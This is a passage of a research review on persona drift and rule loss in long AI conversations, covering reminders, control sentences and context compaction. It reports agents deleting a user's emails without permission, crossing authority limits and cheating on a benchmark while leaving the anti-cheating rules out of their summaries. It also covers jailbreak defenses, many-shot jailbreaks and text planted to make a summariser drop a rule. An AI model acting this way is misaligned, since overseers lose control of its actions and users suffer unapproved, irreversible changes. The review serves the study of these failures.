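Later work suggests that the content of the conversation affects compliance. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families in conversations of up to 50 turns. Each conversation contained one instruction that a program could check, such as answering in three sentences or never using a certain password. The researchers filled the turns with everyday questions or dialogue, and edited the earlier assistant replies so that they all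 followed the instruction or all broke it. Every model complied more often after replies that followed the instruction. Compliance was much lower after replies that broke it, and the difference grew as the conversation got longer.

At 50 turns of question-and-answer filler, the conversations were almost equal in length, averaging 4,745 tokens when the replies followed the instruction and 4,865 when they broke it. If behaviour depended only on length, it would have been nearly the same in both. The result also suggests that a reminder can still help after it is no longer in the context. If it leads to one reply that follows the instruction, that reply stays in the context and makes similar replies more likely.

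Robinette and colleagues also tried six remedies, which improved compliance by up to 79%.

### Whether drift levels off

If instructions just faded, drift should keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report that it settles at a plateau, and that reminders lower the plateau. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the tested model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation and has the original goal in view. They model the divergence at turn t, written D_t, as

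D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The term g_t(D_t) is a systematic pull that depends on the current divergence, η_t is bounded noise, and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. The plateau D* is the divergence at which the expected change is zero. Dongre and colleagues estimate it by fitting a straight line, change = a + b × D_t, and taking D* = −a / b. A negative b means that high divergence tends to be followed by a fall.

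They used two tasks. In the first, a model repeatedly rewrites a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user makes conflicting requests, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. This runs for eight turns, with reminders at turns 3 and 6. In the second, the model plays a customer of a shop or an airline in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The reminders restate the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. They lowered the average divergence in τ-bench only modestly:

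| Model playing the customer | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 11.8% |

Another model scored how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal. The scores rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

Reminders had a less consistent effect on the estimated plateau, which fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. Dongre and colleagues nevertheless describe a consistent fall.

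It's also unclear whether the fitted lines show anything pulling the model back. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, b is −1.05. If b were exactly −1, the next turn's divergence wouldn't depend on the current one, as would happen if the model differed from GPT-4.1 by a constant amount plus random scatter. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b is −2.44. Taken literally, every departure from the plateau leads to a larger one on the other side, so the plateau isn't stable. An eight-turn conversation contains only seven changes to fit, so neither value is very reliable. The safer conclusion is that divergence didn't grow uncontrollably over these short conversations, and that reminders reduced it somewhat in τ-bench.

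### When to remind, and with what

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of reminders in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They wanted language models to play students with ADHD in tests of educational software. The models stop showing the symptoms as the conversation goes on, so here they drift away from an instructed persona and probably towards their ordinary manner.

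In each conversation, the simulated student tells a friend, played by another model, about the school day. Each side takes 14 turns. After every four turns, four models rate those four messages on 18 symptoms, without seeing the student's instructions. The total score ranges from 0 to 54. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations, covering six conditions, four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) and two levels of symptoms, with 25 repetitions of each combination.

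One condition had no reminders. Four others covered the combinations of two timings and two reminder texts. The software sent the reminder either after the second, fourth and sixth ratings or whenever the symptom score had moved far enough from its first value. The text was either the complete persona description or two fixed sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. In the last condition, a monitoring model compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones and wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences, aimed at whatever had changed.

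| Reminder | First score | Last score | Change per rating after the second | Slower than no reminder by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Full description, when drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Two sentences, when drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
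| Written for the occasion, when drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Reminding the model only once drift appeared worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule, perhaps because a monitor can respond only after the behaviour has changed. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, since the threshold was so easy to cross that the software often reminded the model more than three times. Repeating the full description worked slightly better than the two sentences, but the difference wasn't significant at either level of symptoms alone.

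The tailored instructions did far better, but it's unclear why. They combined fresh wording, details of the current conversation, item-by-item ratings and another model's help, and Leins and colleagues didn't test these separately. The monitor was also given scores on the same 18 symptoms used to judge the result, so it could steer the student towards better scores on those symptoms in particular. Even with the tailored instructions, the conversations lost nearly 8 points. Based on the fitted slope, about 6 of those were lost before the second rating, when no reminder could yet have had an effect. An earlier first reminder might have prevented some of that loss.

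The software showed each reminder to the model for one reply and then deleted it, so the study is a good test of whether a reminder has a lasting effect. Any lasting effect seems to have been small. When the software repeated the full description on the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.82 on average over the intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.19 over those that didn't. The second figure includes the steep early fall, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, this condition differed significantly from no reminders only at the third, fifth and seventh ratings, which are the ones that followed a reminder. The last scores in the table therefore make the fixed schedule look better than it was, because its final reminder came just before them.

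On the Bayesian account, deleting a reminder removes its evidence, so we would expect a relapse. We would also expect the better replies it produced to keep some influence, as the compliant replies did for Robinette and colleagues. One reply in character, followed by an ordinary one, may have had too little influence to detect. We would see the same pattern if the model mostly reacted to the latest message.

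Unlike Dongre and colleagues, Leins and colleagues saw no plateau by the end of their conversations. They suggest, but didn't test, that in customer service the other party's requests keep bringing up the customer's goal, whereas the friend in their conversations never restated the student's persona. If so, a partner's ordinary replies can act as unintended reminders.

Including the instruction in every input may not be enough either. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the model's input for every turn and always includes the user's standing instruction. In the paper's worked example, the user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r. The system complied at turn 1, failed at turn 4 and complied again at turn 10, while an ordinary chat model failed at turns 4 and 10. A single example is little evidence of how often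 either outcome occurs.

### How much evidence a reminder must supply

The invented numbers from earlier illustrate how strong a reminder would have to be. The unwanted persona starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, and each turn adds 0.405 units of evidence for it, which multiplies its odds by 1.5. Ten turns add about 4.05 units and multiply the odds by about 58. To cancel this shift, a reminder every ten turns must supply about 4.05 units for the Assistant, which means it must be about 58 times more probable in a conversation with the Assistant than in one with the unwanted persona.

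An automatically inserted reminder such as "Remember to be honest and harmless" fits a conversation with a well-behaved assistant, but it also fits one in which the assistant has begun to misbehave and somebody is trying to stop it. In a novel, a character who keeps getting warnings is often the one about to break the rules. A reminder that names a specific offence could even be slight evidence that the Assistant is not well behaved.

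If each copy of a reminder counted as new evidence, more frequent reminders could each be weaker. A ratio of about 7.6 would be enough for a reminder every five turns, and 1.5 for one every turn. But under the equation, each copy probably doesn't count as new evidence, because each term depends on how probable a message is given everything before it. Once the same reminder has appeared at turns 10, 20 and 30, it is predictable at turn 40 whichever persona is speaking. The ratio for the fourth copy is therefore close to 1, and its logarithm is close to zero.

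Suppose the first reminder supplies the full 4.05 units and each later one supplies half as much as the one before. However long the conversation, the reminders together supply less than the 8.11 units that the unwanted persona gains in 20 turns.

| Reminder after every tenth turn | First turn at which the odds pass even |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| Ratio of 10 every time | 40 |
| Ratio of 58 at first, then half the evidence each time | 42 |
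| Ratio of 58 every time | Never |

The software could avoid this loss by deleting each reminder after use, as Leins and colleagues did, so that each new copy is the only one in the context. But then the effect of earlier reminders doesn't carry over, and the next one has to outweigh all the unwanted evidence since the start, not just the last ten turns of it. The software could also vary the content. A correction about something the model has just done is harder to predict than a fixed sentence, which may be part of why the tailored instructions worked so well.

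Repetition may influence real models more than it would an exact Bayesian. If older evidence loses weight, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' coin tests, a new copy of the instructions replaces one that has lost influence, and the unwanted examples lose influence too. Li and colleagues found that repeated prompts held up best in later turns, which suggests that the copies kept working for at least 16 turns. No test covered here measured how much the tenth or hundredth identical reminder adds when all the earlier ones are still in the context. A fairly cheap experiment could measure this and show whether fixed reminders stay effective throughout a long agent task.

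A reminder can also make things worse if the model misbehaves straight after it, because both the reminder and the bad reply stay in the context. The Assistant is even less likely to defy a clear instruction than to misbehave in a way nobody had forbidden, so the defiance is stronger evidence for the unwanted persona. Software that checks the next reply and deletes it if it is bad would keep this evidence out of the context.

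### Showing good behaviour

A developer can give examples of the Assistant's behaviour instead of describing it. Examples of good conduct should be evidence for the Assistant persona if examples of misconduct are evidence for an unwanted one. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' conversation, in which ordinary how-to exchanges partly restored Qwen's refusals, and with the compliant replies that Robinette and colleagues inserted.

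The results are less encouraging for examples added to a safety prompt. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined two kinds of system prompt with two kinds of example. The role prompt described what the model is, beginning "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", while the task prompt instructed it to give helpful, accurate and safe responses and refuse harmful requests. The developer's examples were either three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals of harmful requests. They then applied six known jailbreak techniques to requests from four safety benchmarks, and another model judged whether each response was safe.

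Both prompts helped a good deal on their own. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, the role prompt raised the share of safe responses from Qwen3-8B under attack from 75.6% to 98.8%, and the task prompt raised it to 93.1%. The effect of adding examples differed between the two prompts (changes in percentage points):

| Model | Role prompt, harmless examples | Role prompt, refusals | Task prompt, harmless examples | Task prompt, refusals |
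|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. Their evidence is stronger for the second claim. The average gains they report for role prompts, 2.0 and 2.2 points, exclude the reasoning model, while the average losses for task prompts, 6.6 and 8.7 points, include it. With all five models included, the average changes for role prompts on AdvBench are +0.1 and −0.9 points. Across the four benchmarks, the average changes are −0.6 and −0.9 points for role prompts and −3.0 and −4.0 for task prompts, but results vary widely between models and datasets for both types of prompt.

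Wang and colleagues' explanation combines the two theories. They propose that examples of safe conduct make a safe persona more likely when the prompt has set up a role, and draw attention away from the instruction when the prompt sets a task. But both prompts are at the start of the context and are about equally long, so the same examples should dilute attention to both. The Bayesian half of the explanation has a similar problem, because three refusals should be evidence for a safe assistant under either prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the mechanism.

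The study is weak evidence about drift because it used only three examples, tested mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used single-prompt attacks rather than long conversations. But it shows that developers can't assume every well-behaved example helps. Examples of refusals may be especially risky, since they made Qwen3-8B less safe with either kind of prompt.

### Control text at fixed intervals

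Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, proposes that the operator insert reminders, called control sentences, throughout the context after every t tokens, even in the middle of a long user message. The software can also stop a model during its reasoning (the text that some models write before they answer), insert the control sentence and let the model continue. Rivasseau suggests that this might prevent scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend.

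The argument rests on the share of the context that the operator controls. Let s_p be the length of the system prompt, s_ice the length of a control sentence and l the length of the context. Then

operator's share = s_p / l + s_ice / t

Without control sentences, the operator's share of the context shrinks towards zero as the context grows. Repeating a control sentence of s_ice tokens every t tokens keeps that share at or above s_ice / t. For example, a 50-token sentence every 1,000 tokens keeps it at 5% or more.

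Rivasseau ran no experiment, and the formula describes only text length. To draw conclusions about behaviour, he assumes that the model's attention follows the share of tokens and that more attention gives more control. But the attention that Li and colleagues measured didn't follow the share of tokens, since it stayed level while the model's reply grew. On the Bayesian account, control depends instead on whether each control sentence supplies as much evidence as the t tokens before it, and an attacker can choose what those tokens contain. His claim that the method should give "arbitrarily strong security guarantees" therefore doesn't follow, even if the method helps in practice.

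Inserting text inside a long message addresses a weakness of ordinary reminders. A many-shot jailbreak can deliver hundreds of shots in one message, so a reminder every ten turns can't interrupt them, and software can add only one reminder, at the end. In the invented example, that single reminder would need a likelihood ratio of about 40 trillion after 100 shots to bring the odds back to even. Real models discount extra shots, so the true figure would be lower, but one short sentence is still weak against a hundred examples. Control sentences spread through the message would each have to counter only a few shots, though the problem of repetition would also apply to them.

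The one deployed example that Rivasseau found is Anthropic's "long-conversation reminder" for its Claude models, which he says the company tested in September and October 2025. During long conversations, Anthropic reminded Claude to stay objective and to watch for signs that the user was becoming too emotionally dependent on it. Some users complained that the reminders, which arrived every few messages, kept returning Claude to its standard manner and away from the personality they had built up with it.

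Rivasseau takes these complaints as confirmation that the method works. They are reasonable evidence that repeated reminders can change a model's tone in real conversations, including long ones. They don't show whether Claude gave less harmful advice or would have resisted deliberate attempts to change its behaviour. The complaints also suggest a drawback besides the extra tokens. A reminder triggered by length appears in every long conversation, including many where the user has asked for a different character and nothing has gone wrong.

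## Restarting, trimming and summarising the context

Software can delete the text that caused the drift instead of adding a reminder that has to outweigh it. Most agents already shorten their history, since a model accepts only a limited number of tokens. Deletion should help whether the model infers a persona from the old text or merely copies it. But the same text also contains the user's rules and the state of the task, which the agent still needs.

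There are four main ways to restart or shorten a context. A full restart opens a new context that contains little more than the system prompt and a statement of the task. Truncation drops the oldest messages. Clipping removes chosen parts, such as the results of old tool calls, or cuts the history back to the last few exchanges whenever it reaches a set length. In compaction by summary, a model summarises the work so far, and the summary replaces the history.

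| Operation | Evidence deleted | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full restart | The whole conversation | The system prompt and anything the developer carries over |
| Truncation | The oldest messages, including any rules in them | Recent messages, word for word |
| Clipping | Chosen items, or all but the last few exchanges | The rest, word for word |
| Compaction by summary | The original wording of whatever the summary replaces | Whatever the summary states or implies |

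*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into selection, which keeps some of the original items, and generation, which writes new text. Among coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI use generated summaries. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode can also discard or compress old tool results.

This distinction matters for drift because selection removes terms from the sum in the log-odds equation, while summarising replaces them with a new term.

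Selection and generation share a weakness because the software must shorten the context before anyone knows what the next request will need. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that generation can answer some kinds of question with less space than selection, but a real summariser may do much worse than the best possible method. They gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether an item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same space. Remembering 15,000 items is much harder than remembering five rules, but the test shows that a summary can lose information even when the summariser has been told to expect questions about it.

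### How a summary can carry drift forward

The invented numbers from earlier show how drift could survive compaction. The unwanted persona reaches even odds at about 9.2 units of evidence, and each turn adds 0.405. Suppose the software compacts the context every 20 turns and each summary keeps half of the evidence it replaces. The 20 turns in each cycle then add 8.1 units.

| Cycle | Evidence before compaction | Probability of the unwanted persona | Evidence after compaction | Probability of the unwanted persona |
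|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 25% | 4.1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 12.2 | 95% | 6.1 | 4% |
| 3 | 14.2 | 99% | 7.1 | 11% |
| 4 | 15.2 | 99.8% | 7.6 | 17% |
| Limit | 16.2 | 99.9% | 8.1 | 25% |

The first cycle never reaches even odds, but the second does at its 13th turn because it starts with the 4.1 units that the first summary kept. In this example the model behaves fairly well right after every compaction, so a developer who tested it only then would miss the problem.

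If k is the fraction that each summary keeps, then the evidence before the nth compaction is

8.1 × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

This approaches 8.1 / (1 − k), which exceeds 9.2 whenever k is above about 0.12. A full restart sets k to zero.

Nobody seems to have measured k in a real agent. It could be close to zero for a dry list of files and test results, but high for a summary containing a sentence such as "the user wants blunt answers and the assistant has agreed to drop its usual caution", which may be as informative as the many turns it replaces. A high k is more likely because the model that did the work usually writes the summary too, and may write it in the voice it has drifted into. Each later summary then builds on the previous one.

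### Drift in real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction resets drift in practice. They collected 57 long sessions from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex, mostly to write software. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Claude Code or Codex had compacted the context at least once in 42 of them, which gave 169 compactions to study.

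Asking an agent about itself in the middle of a job would add text to the context and could affect everything that followed. Ding and colleagues therefore used forked probes, in which they copied the context at a chosen point, asked the model a question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. They asked 25 questions about the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and views on coding, and each began by asking the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. The main results come from the five questions on coding, such as which programming language the model likes best. A model might answer in a fresh chat that it doesn't have preferences, but after a long session it might pick Python and praise its instant feedback.

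Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without knowing what context had preceded it. For comparison, the same models answered the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. The measure of drift is then

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

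If length alone changed the answers, both scores would fall together and the gap would stay near zero.

In the comparison between models, 23 models from ten organisations read the same transcript of a session with 1,242 user turns, in which a Claude model working as an agent had taken 9,643 steps. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. Averaged over 12 points in the session, it was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of 1.00, but it was measured at only one point. For most of the models, the test therefore measures how far they adopt another model's manner from a transcript, and we can't tell how far they would drift during their own work.

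The size of the effect is uncertain. Over all 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering, the average gap was only 0.165. When Ding and colleagues had five models judge the answers, the judges disagreed about whether the average gap was positive, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. The ranking of models was more stable, and Qwen3-32B showed the shift in every session. The change was also mild, since the models still gave assistant-like answers about their identity and saying they liked Python isn't misconduct.

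Drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then declined slightly. A closer look at the start of one session showed that some models shifted almost at once, others took tens of steps, and one barely changed. The main measurements used a fixed window of text, which could hide a slow build-up, but repeating them with the full context showed the same pattern. A shuffled session, or one from an unrelated project, shifted the answers by a similar amount.

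The models therefore seem to respond more to the kind of text they are reading than to the history of one collaboration. A Bayesian reader could behave this way if the opening of a coding session were enough to show what sort of assistant was speaking. A model that only picked up the transcript's style would also behave this way. But the slow accumulation in the invented example doesn't describe this kind of drift well.

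Compaction did not reliably reset the drift. Across the 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the ±0.08 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. A change of 0.08 would be about half the average gap, so the result is good evidence against a full reset but weaker evidence against a partial one. The result also doesn't show that the summaries carried drift forward. If an unrelated coding session can shift a model about as much, any coding text left after compaction, including the summary itself, could be enough to produce the shift again.

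Adding an anchor, a short exchange of about 78 tokens, worked much better than compaction. The anchor contains a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and a request for a single shell command with no introduction, along with an example. With the anchor, nearly all the models scored close to the maximum.

The reminder comes close to telling the model how to answer the test questions, so the result may not show a cure. Ding and colleagues also tried the anchor on four output formats that it didn't demonstrate. It raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of a persona worked just as well. Restating the instructions raised the persona scores as high as the anchor did. The anchor is probably an effective reminder that doesn't act on drift specifically.

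### Losing the user's rules

Deleting text from the context can also cause misconduct. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had rapidly deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user told the agent to carry on but did not approve any deletion.

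Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%).

When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell from 30 to 13. The restated rule was explicit and recent, but it still didn't always work. Both versions of the test used the same summaries, and in the example Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam. In such a case, the restated rule conflicts with a false account of what the user wanted.

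The share of rules that summaries lose depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 hand-written rules into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions, and found that the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They used a model to extract 269 user-stated constraints from 44 real coding sessions, and found that about 19% were missing from the next summary, or 24.5% according to a different judge.

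The two figures measure different things. Most of the inserted rules had nothing to do with the surrounding text, some of which consisted of separate conversations joined together, and the 17% average includes crude methods such as keeping only the last five turns. The constraints in the real sessions included descriptions of the product itself, which a summary needs in order to continue the work. When Salle and colleagues separated the constraints by type, the losses were very uneven:

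| Type of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Wang and colleagues likewise found that summaries were worst at preserving rules about how to reach an answer. This is probably because a summariser writes down what the agent needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without knowing that it must leave a certain folder alone, but it may then break that rule.

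Users can make rules slightly more likely to survive summarisation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries kept more rules when the user marked them as important or repeated them, though repetition stopped helping after about 30 turns. Rules near the end of the history usually survived better than rules at the start. Shorter histories made a bigger difference, with retention of around 90% in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens. This suggests compacting earlier, but that also means compacting more often, and each compaction may lose a rule.

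Salle and colleagues measured these repeated losses on ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Its three rules against cheating forbid copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything derived from the original. On average, summaries omitted 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed a lot. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

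The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so losing the rules didn't start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead contribute to the loss of the rules, as an agent in the middle of a forbidden action has little reason to write the rule into its summary. If so, a summary by a drifted model could keep evidence for the unwanted behaviour and leave out the instruction against it.

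### When a missing rule leads to a violation

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect of missing rules more directly. In each scenario, an agent received a rule, did enough harmless work to trigger compaction, and then got a request that broke the rule. A typical rule forbade emails to anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke the rules while the full history was visible, but broke them in 30% of episodes after compaction. In a check on five of the models, they broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. Some of those episodes included text written to make the summariser omit the rule, which is a danger for any agent that reads material from outsiders.

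Several of Chen's comparisons point to the summary as the cause:

- GLM-5.1 broke no rules when it read an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and putting the rule back into the same summary returned the figure to 0%.
- GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when working from its own summaries, but in 53% when DeepSeek had written them.
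- Cutting the maximum length of the summary from 300 words to 15 reduced the share that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. Violations rose from 7% to 28%.

An agent can commit these violations while remaining entirely in the Assistant persona, because it no longer has the rule. When Chen never stated the rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, since sending an email to an external lawyer is an ordinary thing for a helpful assistant to do. Most of the rules that decayed prohibited ordinary actions like this. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for rules against things like destroying a production database, which the models often refuse to do without being told.

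To separate three possible causes of unauthorised actions, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether its summary left out the limits on its authority, and whether a forbidden action was available. The agents worked on legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces and always had a permitted way to complete them. Violations were frequent only when the summary left out the limits and the forbidden action was available. Under those conditions, five models crossed the limits in 55% of runs in the main experiment and 62% in ten further kinds of workplace. Restoring the limits reduced the 62% rate to zero, although the forbidden action was still available.

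They then compared two kinds of summary. Agents never crossed the limits when their summaries kept them, but crossed them in 87% of runs when the summaries left them out. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the result shows how much damage an omission can do, but not how often omissions happen. It is still good evidence that shortening the context is safe in this respect if the summary keeps the limits.

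A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), five models proposed no unsafe action in 90 runs, although rules were missing or damaged in some of the contexts. Those runs ended with neutral requests such as "resolve the ticket". Chen's scenarios ended with a request for the forbidden action itself, and Ying and colleagues made a forbidden shortcut available at a critical moment. The difference makes sense, because a rule only changes behaviour when the agent would otherwise break it. Rules could therefore go missing for months without a developer noticing.

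### Agents that copy their own replies

Some of the text worth deleting was written by the agent itself. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied agents that alternate between taking an action and reading its result. As the history grows, these agents tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier replies even when the results require a new approach. The earlier replies act like unintended few-shot examples, so an agent in a maze may keep trying the same moves.

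Wan and colleagues found a matching pattern in the models' attention. When writing the tenth token of a reply, for instance, a model gave unusual weight to tokens near the tenth position of its previous replies. Total attention to those replies grew as the conversation got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable. This looks more like copying than like inferring a character. The plain persona account also doesn't predict this kind of drift, because a model doing exact Bayesian inference wouldn't shift on average from reading its own output. Deleting the old replies should help whether the model is copying them or inferring a character from them.

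To test this, the researchers compared four ways of handling the history in eight environments, including mazes, online shopping and games. One kept everything. A sliding window kept the last six exchanges. Clipping let the history grow to 12 exchanges and then cut it to the latest one. The summary method made the same cut but added a summary of what it removed. The average scores were:

| Model | Full history | Sliding window | Clipping | Clipping plus summary |
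|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

All three models performed worst with the full context. Clipping without a summary worked at least as well as clipping with one, so most of the benefit of summarising seems to come from deleting text. Clipping also reduced position-matching attention by about 7%.

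Deeper cuts gave higher scores when the limit was 12 exchanges. With Qwen3-8B, cutting back to one exchange gave a score of 68.9, compared with 62.1 for six and 60.7 for 11. We would expect this if a few remaining replies are enough to keep the pattern going. But too little history also lowered the score, to 62.2 when the limit was two exchanges, presumably because the agent couldn't learn from what it had already tried.

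Agents need to keep more of their context for tasks that depend on old information. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, agents scored 29.3 when clipping from 12 exchanges to six, and 25.0 when clipping to none. The margins of error were nearly 2 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The results were clearer for agents that had only a summary and the current observation. They answered before running out of steps 64% of the time, compared with 29% for agents that had no summary, but their early answers scored only 37.4, compared with 56.0. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summary misled them. Keeping six original exchanges alongside the summary removed the problem.

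In the tests, the model also read its context two to seven times faster with clipping than with a sliding window. A model can reuse earlier computation if the start of its context hasn't changed. Clipping changes the start only when it makes a cut, whereas a sliding window changes it on every turn.

Wan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it chose after a short history over those it chose after a long one. With the full history, training raised its score from 54.4 to 59.0, still well below its score with clipping, which rose from 68.9 to 72.5. The environments reward exploration, and none of them tests whether an agent keeps its persona or obeys a user's rules, so cutting back to a single exchange may not be safe elsewhere.

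### What a restart costs

A bare restart uses almost no tokens, but the agent loses any information that was only in its context. Coding agents keep much of their progress in files, which they can read again. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens and found little effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their contexts 15 to 28 times per run on average. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at that threshold. These results come from a handful of tasks with fixed goals. If a user changed their mind halfway through a task, less of the information the agent needed would be in files.

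A context that has shifted a model's behaviour can also contain information that helps it with its task. At 25 points in coding sessions, Ding and colleagues compared how well three models filled in the details of the next tool call after reading either a real Claude session or an equally long session from an unrelated task. The Claude session helped all three, but the benefit nearly disappeared when the recent work in that session wasn't on the current task. When the researchers counted missing and unreadable calls as failures, the gain was statistically significant for only one model. The gain probably came from file names, error messages and code that a restart would delete along with the drift.

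The alternative is to restart with a new summary of the complete history, so that errors don't pass from one summary to the next. Tirmazi and colleagues work out what this would cost with Claude Fable 5. Reading 800,000 tokens at $10 per million costs $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary at $50 per million costs $5. Writing the summary takes around 26 minutes at about 65 tokens per second. They conclude that a full restart for every query would be too slow and expensive, and that this is why agents summarise their previous summaries.

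Their argument is convincing when applied to every query, but less so for an occasional restart. At the same prices, a 10,000-token handover note would cost $8.50 and take under three minutes to write, which may be acceptable once or twice a day. However, like any summary, the note could carry drift or omit a rule. It could be written by a different model that hasn't picked up the working model's voice, but this may hurt performance. GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write its summaries. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult didn't improve scores either.

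### Keeping rules outside the summary

A developer can avoid many of these losses by not relying on the summariser to preserve rules. The simplest way is to put the rules in the system prompt, provided the software leaves it intact. Chen placed the same rules in different parts of the context before compacting it. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in a protected system message, but they rose by 50 percentage points when it was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

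Users state many rules during the conversation, when the system prompt is already fixed. Chen stores these rules separately and reinserts them word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. Unlike reminders repeated every few turns, the reinserted rules don't accumulate, because each compaction removes the previous copy.

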